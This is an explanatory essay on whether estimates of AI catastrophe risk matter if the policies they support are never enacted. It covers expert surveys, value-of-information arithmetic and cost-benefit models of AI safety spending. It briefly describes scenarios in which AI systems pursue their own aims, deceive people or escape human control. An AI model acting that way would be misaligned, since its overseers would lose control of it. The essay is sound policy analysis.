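# Do probability estimates of AI catastrophe matter if the policies they support are never enacted?

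## The estimates, the policies and the two views

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to outperform people at most kinds of work, and many of the researchers who build it see some chance that this ends very badly. Some fear that people will use powerful systems to make weapons or seize power, and others fear that the systems will pursue their own aims and nobody will be able to stop them. Over the past decade, researchers and forecasters have estimated how likely such outcomes are. A risk estimate is a stated probability that AI causes a defined catastrophe within a stated period. A catastrophe here means human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or mass death on a scale the source defines.

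People who publish estimates of AI risk often want governments to act on them. The laws they call for range from modest reporting duties to a worldwide ban on the most powerful systems. Legislatures may never pass these laws, which raises the question of whether the estimates would still be useful.

### What a usable estimate has to state

Suppose an expert says the risk from AI is 20%. A legislator can do little with that figure without knowing what event the expert means, by what date, under what policies, and whose judgement it is.

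Estimates quoted as "the risk from AI" can refer to different events, and the choice of event can change the number more than anything else. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that runs forecasting tournaments and expert panels, asked AI experts about two such events. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median chance that by 2050 AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period was 1% if AI advances slowly and 5% if it advances rapidly.

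The period an estimate covers matters because a 10% risk of catastrophe within a decade calls for action now, while the same risk by 2100 may leave time to learn more first.

People leave out policy more often than anything else, and the omission can turn an estimate upside down. Write *r₀* for the risk if governments do not adopt some policy, *r₁* for the risk if they do, and *q* for the chance that they do. A forecaster's overall estimate is then

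*q* × *r₁* + (1 − *q*) × *r₀*.

Two forecasters might agree that the risk is 20% without the policy and 5% with it (the numbers are invented). If one thinks adoption is 80% likely, their overall estimate is 8%. If the other thinks it is 10% likely, theirs is 18.5%. They disagree only about politics. A legislator would be wrong to take the 8% as a sign that no law is needed, since the estimate is low because the forecaster expects a law. A conditional estimate, which assumes that a given policy is or is not in force, avoids this mistake by giving *r₀* and *r₁* separately. Some forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel did include politics in their answers, expecting smaller disasters to bring protective mandates before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

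*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme case of estimates differing between groups. The audience at a public event at Harvard answered a question about extinction or permanent disempowerment that the organisers had adapted from a survey of AI researchers. The researchers' median was 5%, while the audience's was between 40% and 60%. The audience had chosen to attend, its version of the question included the word "unimpeded", and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the people and how much from the wording.

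A person's overall estimate of AI risk is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". People usually give it without a time frame, a definition or any assumption about policy. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, regards predictions of imminent doom as irresponsible but carefully collects several. He cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of human extinction at about 50%. That estimate specifies an event, but the cited statement gives no time frame, and Klainerman records no assumption about policy.

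Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that things go "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, quotes this estimate. The quoted words don't specify a date, and they would cover extinction, a lasting dictatorship or a terrible war that people recover from.

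An estimate can state its outcome, time frame and policy assumption in one sentence. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the chance of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. That may be far too high, but a reader can tell what it means and, after three years, whether it came true. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but did not state a policy assumption.

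Lists of p(doom) figures make the estimates harder to interpret because they leave out any context the estimates came with. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 50%, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists it as 10–20%.

### Where the numbers come from

Surveys and tournaments at least ask everyone the same question. The most cited are those of AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that surveys people who have published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on the October 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered. The team randomly assigned different versions of its extinction question to see how much the wording mattered. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote that the results of a 2024 round were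 still to come. The 2023 answers are still the usual basis for comparison. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) used those answers as the human benchmark when it put the question to 241 language models.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. It brought together subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and paid them for persuading one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that few changed their minds. In a later project, the institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI examine the reasons for their disagreement. Since then it has started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose ninth wave produced the 2026 figures above.

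A second recent source is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts conducted in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasoning and answer again. This one asked about 24 risks. The table shows the risk with the highest figure, "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or loss of control.

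| Source and date | Sample | What the question asked | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016, 2022 and 2023 (Grace and colleagues); history | AI researchers | Long-run effect of machines that beat people at every task is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"; no period | 5% each time |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 (Grace and colleagues); history | 1,321 AI researchers | AI advances lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"; no period | 5% |
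| Same survey; history | 655 AI researchers | Same event, within 100 years | 5% |
| Same survey; history | 661 AI researchers | Same event, through "human inability to control future advanced AI systems"; no period | 10% |
| Persuasion Tournament, June–October 2022 (figures in Grace and colleagues); history | AI experts; 88 superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3%; 0.38% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, project on disagreement; history | 22 people, in a concerned and a sceptical group | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20%; 0.12% |
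| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 272 experts, each rating risks in their own field | Dangerous capabilities cause, for example, over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses by late 2030 | 21.5% under business as usual; 12% with "pragmatic mitigations" (means, not medians) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI advances slowly; 10% if rapidly |

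The rows marked as history record what people believed before 2025 and should not be quoted as current opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the tournament's forecasters had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters most of all. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, where it had been since 2016. Researchers may think the danger has little to do with the date, or they may simply write 5% to mean "small, but not nothing".

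No row gets all four parts right. The 2026 panel specifies the event and the period, and it conditions on how fast AI advances, but it does not specify what governments do. Saeri and colleagues separate a world that carries on as it is now from one in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts against the risks. But their threshold is low and broad enough that a financial loss with no deaths would count. They deliberately kept the description of those efforts short, and concede that experts may have imagined different packages of measures. The drop from 21.5% to 12% is therefore some evidence that experts think precautions work, but not that any particular law would.

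The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* is a better example to follow, though it covers a narrower danger. For the study, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. They also estimated how that risk would change if language models reached certain abilities and if particular safeguards were in place. An official can subtract one estimate from another to see how much a safeguard is expected to reduce the risk.

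Some surveys measure attitudes to AI risk without estimating its probability. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, and more than three quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. An expert could agree with that whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%. Individual estimates range from near zero to 99%.

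### What the numbers are for

The policies that people defend with these estimates range roughly from mild to strict. The mildest is disclosure, which legally requires AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Next come outside audits, which give independent examiners enough access to check whether a developer's claims are true. Licensing requires a developer to get official permission before it trains or releases a model above some level of capability. A pause stops everyone from building more powerful systems for a time. The strictest policy is a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost everything. A policy is enacted when a government adopts it as a binding law or executive rule. A company's voluntary pledge does not count.

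Each step up costs more and needs more countries to agree, so feasibility, the chance of enactment in time to affect the risk, probably falls with each step. The estimates alone don't show which step to take. The treaty proposal that quotes Amodei belongs at the top of the ladder, and it also cites Yoshua Bengio's 20% and the 38% of surveyed researchers who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but someone who wanted only audits could cite the same figures. Supporting a ban over audits would require an estimate of the risk under each policy, and none of these figures is conditional on either one.

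### Two views of what they are worth

According to what may be called the adoption view, risk estimates are worthless in practice unless governments adopt the policies. It is a common enough reaction, but no author seems to have argued it in print from start to finish. The following is a reconstruction:

1. A risk estimate has practical worth only if it leads somebody to do something that lowers the risk.
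2. Only binding rules can lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by much.
3. Governments will not enact those rules.
4. So risk estimates have no practical worth.

Premise 1 makes a good deal of sense. A town with no road out and no money for a dyke gains little from a better flood forecast. The case for premise 2 is that a company or country that slows down alone gives a rival the lead without reducing the danger. The treaty proposal likewise argues that halting the race would require coordination among all relevant companies and governments, but it concludes that they should coordinate, not that estimates are useless if they don't.

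The adoption view differs from the more familiar complaint that the numbers are bad, because it would apply even to a perfectly accurate estimate. Klainerman quotes a version of that familiar complaint from the Palantir executive Shyam Sankar, who objects that putting "disputed moral judgments and uncertain prophecies into an equation" does not produce scientific facts. Sankar's objection would stand even if every parliament passed a ban.

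The opposing position, the feasibility view, holds that credible estimates help determine which policies become politically possible. On this view, premise 3 treats political feasibility as settled when the estimates can still change it. Politicians respond to what they think is dangerous, what their voters and advisers think, and whether serious people support a proposal. A careful estimate can change all of these years before a vote, so judging it by what would pass today is premature.

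Parts of this view have defenders in print. In AI Impacts' account of its survey, Grace argues that policy decisions are already bets on guesses about the future, so a government that declines to regulate is also acting on an estimate, though an unspoken one. She adds that the survey disproved the reassuring belief that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. But she calls the figures rough, and thinks they are often a better reason for urgent analysis than for acting on the exact numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls even subjective estimates important inputs for policy decisions. Neither source claims that estimates make laws feasible, which is a causal claim that needs evidence from politics.

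If "will not enact" in premise 3 means only that governments have not enacted the policy yet, the argument fails, because any estimate that contributes to a law must come before the law. The experts on the 2026 panel thought governments might still act. Their median forecast gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU restricts the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey ended, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order was binding, but it did not meet the panel's definition because the models had already been released.

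Whether enactment can wait depends on the risk estimate. Assuming AI advances rapidly, the panel's median estimates of the risk that AI kills a tenth of humanity are 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100. Most of the danger would then lie after 2030, and a law passed in 2034 could still come before it. (This may be too optimistic, because people could lose control of AI well before anyone dies.) If Williams's estimate of 70% within three years is right, the same law would probably come too late. Even someone who cares only about enactment therefore has a reason to want good estimates.

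If premise 3 means that enactment is unlikely, the conclusion must be weaker. A small chance that a policy passes reduces the expected value of the estimates behind it, but not to zero, and with stakes this high that value may still be large. On the feasibility view, the estimates may also raise the chance of enactment.

The adoption view has full force only if the policies are never enacted, premise 2 is true and nothing short of law makes much difference. The first of these claims is the hardest to know in advance. A failed bill shows only that one legislature rejected it once. The claim that no government will ever enact a policy in time is a political forecast, and it needs a stated event, period and probability as much as any p(doom) does.

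## What decision theory says a risk estimate is worth

Decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, offers a way to measure what an estimate is worth. An estimate's value of information is how much better someone can expect a decision to turn out because they learned the estimate before making it. The best argument for the adoption view is that an estimate that cannot change any decision has a value of zero, however accurate it is.

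### Information and the choices it can change

In 1961, Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* included the value of information in a general theory of experiments and decisions. According to Manning's textbook chapter *Beyond Bayesian inference*, they extended Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising beliefs, to choices, including whether to pay for more evidence. *The Value of Information in War*, a short article, credits the theory of the value of information to later work by Ronald Howard of Stanford University, in 1966.

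To find the value of information, start with the best choice on present knowledge and work out its expected payoff. Then take each answer one might learn, find the best choice in the light of it, and average the payoffs, with more weight on likelier answers. The value is the difference:

value of information = E[ max E(payoff of an action, given the answer) ] − max E(payoff of an action)

Here E means an average weighted by probability, and max means the best of the available actions.

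The article on war illustrates the idea with an umbrella. There is a 10% chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a $500 suit, so going without an umbrella has an expected cost of $50. If an umbrella costs $20, the suit's owner should buy one every time when there is no forecast. With a perfect forecast, they buy one only on wet days, at an average cost of $2, so the forecast is worth $18. If all the shops are shut, the forecast is worth nothing, because the owner will go out without an umbrella whatever they learn.

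Information can also be worthless to someone with many options, if the same option is best whatever the answer. Lecture notes for *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois course on engineering decisions, describe an investor who consults a clairvoyant whose forecasts are always correct. The investor already prefers a high-risk stock, and still buys it after learning that the market will rise. The clairvoyant is worth paying only because a different forecast might have changed the investor's decision.

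If no government will ever enact the policies that estimates of AI risk support, then doing nothing is the only option governments have, and even perfect knowledge of the risk has no value for that decision.

### A worked example

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, and a policy costs 2 units and halves the risk. (The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.) If *p* is the risk without the policy, the expected loss is 100*p*. The policy prevents half of that loss, so its net benefit is 50*p* − 2. The policy's break-even probability, the risk at which its expected benefit equals its cost, is therefore 4%.

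Suppose an adviser thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 20%. The policy has a net benefit of −1 if the risk is 2% and 8 if it is 20%. The average is 3.5, so an adviser who cannot find out more should recommend the policy. If the probability that the government enacts the adviser's recommendation is *q*, the recommendation is worth 3.5*q*.

With a perfect estimate, the adviser knows whether the risk is 20% or 2%, which are equally likely. If it is 20%, the adviser recommends the policy, which is worth 8*q*. If it is 2%, the adviser recommends nothing and avoids the loss. The average value is 4*q*, which is 0.5*q* more than without the estimate.

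Improving the advice from 3.5 to 4 is worth 0.5*q*, where *q* is the probability that the advice is enacted. That is zero at *q* = 0, as the adoption view holds, and only 0.025 at *q* = 5%. But this calculation treats *q* as fixed, and on the feasibility view, publishing an estimate can change it. Suppose publishing a 20% estimate raises *q* from 5% to 10%. Advice without the estimate was worth 3.5 × 0.05 = 0.175, and advice with it is worth 4 × 0.10 = 0.40. Of the 0.225 gained, 0.025 comes from better advice and 0.20 from feasibility. (Counting the effects in the other order makes the shares 0.05 and 0.175.) If estimates raise the chance of adoption this much, the adoption view leaves out most of their value. Decision theory cannot show that they do, which would take evidence about real officials and voters.

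The same influence does harm when the estimate is wrong. Suppose the published figure is 20% and the true risk is 2%. The policy then loses 1 if it passes, so raising *q* from 5% to 10% doubles the expected loss from 0.05 to 0.10. Publishing gains 0.40 if the 20% figure is right (five percentage points of *q*, times 8) and loses 0.05 if the true risk is 2%. For an adviser unsure which is the case, publishing has positive expected value as long as the 20% figure has more than a one-in-nine chance of being right.

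That bar is low only because the policy costs little. With a cost of 9, publishing would gain 0.05 if the figure were right and lose 0.40 if it were wrong, so the adviser would need to be eight-ninths sure of the figure. People therefore need better evidence for an estimate when they use it to argue for a costly ban than when they use it to argue for audits, unless the ban would remove much more of the risk.

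Someone has to decide whether to produce an estimate before anyone can be sure that the policy it supports will fail. An oil company might pay for a survey of a site and then fail to get a drilling permit. The survey turned out to be useless, but buying it was a mistake only if the company should have known that it would not get the permit. Similarly, a law's failure does not show that the estimates behind it were worthless when forecasters made them. To show that, one would have to argue that *q* was close to zero at the time, that the estimates could not have raised it, and that they were of no use to anyone else, including AI companies and funders making their own decisions.

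### When the exact number matters

The value of an estimate also depends on the policy's cost. The table keeps everything else in the example the same and assumes that enactment is certain. If the chance of enactment is *q* instead, the values in the last three columns are *q* times as large.

| Cost of the policy | Break-even probability | Value of advice without an estimate | Value of advice with a perfect estimate | Value of the estimate |
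|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4% | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 5.5 | 11% | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 18% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 22% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A policy that costs 0.5 is worth having whether the risk is 2% or 20%, and one that costs 11 is not worth having at either risk, so finding out which risk is correct has no value in either case. The estimate is worth most when the policy costs 5.5. The break-even probability then equals the adviser's average guess of 11%, so without the estimate the adviser has no reason to prefer enacting the policy to rejecting it.

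This holds more generally. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, reviews proofs that, under certain conditions, perfect information is worth most to a decision-maker who is indifferent between two options. If the uncertain option's payoff follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and its average is *c* standard deviations better than the alternative, perfect information is worth

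*σ* × [*φ*(*c*) − *c* × Φ(−*c*)],

where *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. The value shrinks as *c* grows, because a surprise big enough to reverse the choice becomes less likely.

Bickel also shows that information loses value faster than people expect as it becomes less accurate. In his example, an oil company considers a well with an expected value of $10 million and a standard deviation of $20 million. Knowing the well's true value in advance would be worth $3.96 million. For $2 million, the company can buy a seismic survey whose results have a correlation of 0.5 with the true value. By Bickel's formula, the survey is worth only about $0.8 million to a risk-neutral company. That is about a fifth of the value of perfect information, although a correlation of 0.5 might suggest half, which would roughly cover the survey's price.

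An imperfect estimate of AI risk can be worth even less. Suppose the estimate is right four times out of five and the policy is the one that costs 2. If the estimate is 2%, there is still a one-in-five chance that the true risk is 20%, so the average risk is 5.6%. That is above the break-even of 4%, so the adviser should recommend the policy anyway. Because the estimate cannot change the advice, its value of information is zero. It might still change *q*, in which case its whole value would be political. For the policy that costs 5.5, the same estimate would be worth 1.35*q*.

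People who are worried about AI often argue that even a 1% risk of extinction is enough to justify action. Whether it is depends on the action. The break-even probability is the policy's cost divided by the loss it could prevent:

break-even probability = cost of the policy ÷ (cost of the catastrophe × share of the risk removed)

In the worked example, a 1% probability of catastrophe justifies a policy only if the policy costs less than 0.5. Applying this test to real policies requires estimates of their costs and the share of the risk they would remove, which a few economists and philosophers have tried to make.

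### From a risk to a budget

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to events that kill at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

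They then consider a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, the cut would save 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation. US agencies value saving a life based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. At the Department of Transportation's lowest figure, $7 million, saving those lives is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, it is worth $646 billion, which is still more than the package's expected cost.

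These assumptions are deliberately harsh. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk is more realistic, which makes the benefits more than five times the cost. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The benefit in this calculation depends only on how much the package reduces the risk. The total risk, 1.85% a decade, matters only because no policy can remove more risk than there is. Shulman and Thornley say that their estimates need not be very accurate and that it often suffices for the risks to exceed some low value. That seems right, but it means the argument depends on the 0.1-point reduction, and the support for that figure is thin. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and they judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe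 in at least one in a thousand of them. Even on the harsh assumptions, though, the package would break even at about 0.06 points. AI safety and governance make up at most $10 billion of the cost, and on the same terms that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by about one in 65,000. It is hard to know whether a research programme achieves that, and a more precise p(doom) would not help much.

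They also chose their method with feasibility in mind. An argument from the welfare of all future generations would justify much more spending, but also burdens that voters would reject. Agencies already use cost-benefit analysis, so a proposal that passes that test has a better chance of being adopted. A measure that cost $1 trillion for the same 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but could be worth it for a group of countries that shared the cost.

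In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models how the best amount to spend depends on the size of the risk. He assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. He values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations. In his model, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best amount falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to zero if it is 0.1%.

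For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He concedes there is little reason to think this was the right amount.

Nobody knows the true values of most of Jones's inputs, so he also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs, mainly those where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. There is no good evidence on how much a given amount of spending reduces the risk, which is a serious gap. If spending were one-fifth as effective as Jones assumes, the best budget would be zero even at a 1% risk.

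Under Jones's main assumptions, his rougher formula gives a break-even risk of about a third of 1% over the decade, so a 1% risk is more than enough to justify spending. But the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project on disagreement gave a median of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the superforecasters in its earlier tournament gave 0.38% for extinction by the same date. Most of that risk would presumably fall after the next ten years, so anyone who believes those numbers should, by Jones's reasoning, spend nothing. The concerned group's 20% by 2100 implies a large budget unless nearly all of the danger lies far off. Because the two groups are on opposite sides of the break-even risk, evidence that settled their disagreement would be very valuable.

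Martin and Pindyck (2017), in *Death and Destruction*, point out that even if preventing each of five possible catastrophes would be worth the cost on its own, it may be best to prevent only three. Paying to prevent one leaves people poorer, so the next payment reduces their welfare more. This effect hardly matters for research grants, but it would for a programme that took a sixth of GDP.

The break-even probability is hardest to estimate for the strictest policy, which is not building the AI at all. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) compare a world in which people keep control and the economy grows by 1.75% a year with one in which AI takes over the main decisions and growth might be 30% a year, but everyone might die at once. With a discount rate of 3% and the risk aversion they consider realistic, society should refuse the gamble if the chance of extinction is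 above about 0.28%. (Their text gives 0.0028%, apparently a slip, since their table gives 0.0028 as a fraction.) The limit rises to 45% with lower risk aversion and falls to about 0.001% with higher risk aversion.

The range is wide because it depends on an assumption about what wealth is worth. If each doubling of income adds as much to wellbeing as the last, enough growth can make up for a large chance of losing everything, but it cannot if there is a ceiling on how good wealth can make life. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks a similar question about AI that raises growth to 10% a year. In slides from August 2025, Jones gives the highest acceptable risk as 33% on the first assumption. For people who are more averse to risk, it is 2% or less, or 25% if AI also halves death rates.

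A 1% risk is therefore more than enough to rule out building advanced AI under some of these assumptions and far too low under others. The disagreement is about how much people should value growth and longer lives, so better forecasting would not settle it. Growiec and Prettner ask readers to treat their results with caution because hardly anyone has applied this kind of model to extinction.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

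All of these calculations depend on how much a policy changes the risk. An overall risk estimate doesn't show this, because it also includes the forecaster's guess about whether the policy will be enacted. Near the break-even point, relying on the overall estimate can reverse a decision. Suppose a policy costs 2 and lowers the risk from 6% to 3%, which makes it worth having. A forecaster who thinks enactment is 80% likely will publish an estimate of 3.6%, and a legislator who compares that figure with the break-even of 4% will vote no.

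Suppose a policy would cut the risk from 6% to 3%, and the legislature enacts it whenever the published estimate is above 4%. If the forecaster publishes 6%, the policy passes and the risk falls to 3%, but if the forecaster publishes 3%, the policy fails and the risk stays at 6%. No single published estimate can be correct. The forecaster can instead publish two conditional estimates, 6% without the policy and 3% with it, which are both correct however the legislature votes.

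A warning that defeats itself in this way is useful, but it will look bad later. If a government acts on the 6% estimate and no catastrophe follows, critics can call the warning a false alarm, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the government had done nothing. (Most likely, there would have been no catastrophe then either.) People who score forecasters by outcomes would then mark down the most useful ones. Conditional estimates help by recording what the forecaster expected in each case, but they don't entirely solve the problem, because only one of the two conditions ever comes true.

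Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling, especially forecasts about politics. If respected advisers announce that no government will ever restrict AI, campaigners may give up, officials may stop drafting laws, and rival companies may see no point in holding back, which would make restrictions less likely. The third premise of the adoption view, that governments will not enact the rules, is a prediction of this kind.

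### Asking which policy would be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and best-known writers to argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, wants people to stop using p(doom). In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he says he would rather ask people for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that they think would prevent extinction.

Yudkowsky has five complaints about p(doom). The first is that the useful quantity is "action-conditional doom", the risk given what people do. He adds that people with the same number may have very different pictures of how AI works, that forcing a vague intuition into a number may distort it, and that most people have no training in giving probabilities. Finally, he thinks people trade the number at parties as a badge, like a star sign. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, had related reasons for refusing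 to give his own number in an interview. He is not confident in it, and he thinks asking for off-the-cuff figures implies that they matter more than they do.

Yudkowsky's first complaint is correct, for the reasons above. His alternative is also more informative, since someone who answers "outside audits" and someone who answers "a worldwide halt enforced by treaty" learn much more about each other's views than if they had both said 20%.

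Replies to the thread point out problems with Yudkowsky's question too. One critic asks whether "policy" means a UN treaty, American regulation, or a plan that the heads of the leading laboratories have in mind. The same critic objects that several measures might be enough together even if none is enough alone, and that looking for a single sufficient policy pushes people towards dramatic ones. Another commenter answers, fairly, that a set of policies is also a policy. A deeper objection is that every policy leaves some risk of extinction, and Yudkowsky does not say whether "sufficient" means a remaining risk of 50%, 10% or 1%. A defender of the question compares this to insisting on a probability when told that a new hinge would fix a door, but a critic replies that doors are much easier to predict than the future.

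The critics have the stronger argument in this last exchange. Asking which policy would be sufficient still calls for a conditional estimate once "sufficient" means keeping the risk below some level. The question also leaves out cost and provides no way to compare a sufficient policy that has almost no chance of passing with a weaker one that might pass next year. In the worked example, a policy that removed all the risk but had a 1% chance of enactment would do less good than one that removed half of it and had a 10% chance, at equal cost. The post proposes keeping the numbers but asking separately for the risk if people build superintelligence soon with present methods and for the risk all things considered. Several people who replied also want to keep some numbers. One of them, who thinks constantly about which safety plans to work on, says that doing so is impossible without rough probabilities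 of an AI takeover under different circumstances.

A sufficient policy that cannot pass today may still be worth preparing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, recommends that research focus on ensuring humanity can restrict dangerous AI, up to a full halt, "if and when there is sufficient political will". In decision theory terms, this preparation adds an action that a government can choose. A risk estimate of 20% is worth little to a government that has no means of monitoring AI developers or verifying a treaty. If officials have built those means in advance, the same estimate, or a higher one a few years later, can change what the government does.

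## Whether the estimates are credible enough to guide policy

The feasibility view concerns *credible* estimates, so it depends on the published numbers deserving some belief. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that these numbers don't. They accept forecasting extinction as research and grant that the results may help companies, but they object to governments using them, because a government has to explain to the public why it acts.

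They argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to how often similar things have happened, by deriving the probability from a model that both trust, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. They think all three fail for AI.

### Past frequencies

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different group might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Extinction caused by AI has no obvious reference class. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

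They concede that uniqueness is a matter of degree. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research gave rise to the term "superforecaster", points out that a Greek exit from the eurozone looked unprecedented in 2015 but could also be classed as a failed negotiation, or as a country leaving an international agreement. A staff member of the forecasting website Metaculus made the same argument in a reply to the essay. People who refuse to give numbers still describe risks as "negligible" or "very unlikely", which are vaguer forecasts. The reply's best example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, while some news outlets were still publishing articles that predicted no invasion.

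The example shows that a probability for a one-off event can be informative. But neighbouring countries have fought many wars, and the Ukraine question had an answer within weeks, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes on questions like it, which they have not been able to do with extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that giving a unique event a probability is fine in principle, but they think these particular probabilities have no basis.

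Even plentiful data may not make estimates of extinction risk much more reliable. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, uses a data set of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the number of deaths follows a regular statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a three-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years. But the attacks in the data span about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extension covers another seven. If the trend line curved down very slightly, the estimate would be a thousand times smaller.

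Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a reference class themselves. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, openly assumes that AI resembles past technologies closely enough to follow familiar patterns. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, disputes their inference that AI is continuous with past technologies because its effects arrive gradually. If the history of electricity is not evidence that AI is dangerous, it is hard to see how anyone can use it to argue that AI is safe.

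### Models

Astronomers can model the risk of asteroid impacts well. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from these to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor say this works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The unknowns in AI are about technological progress and government. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain, but that assumption is shaky and has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the AI.

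*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen and a co-author, 2026) draws rough estimates of p(doom) from a taxonomy of the ways humanity might survive. Such work makes an argument easier to inspect, but someone still has to supply a number for each branch, and small choices about how to combine the numbers greatly affect the result. For example, the blog post *My P(doom) is 17.42%* reports an estimate that had risen within a year and attributes most of the increase to a change of method. The old method had lowered the estimate by more than a factor of ten.

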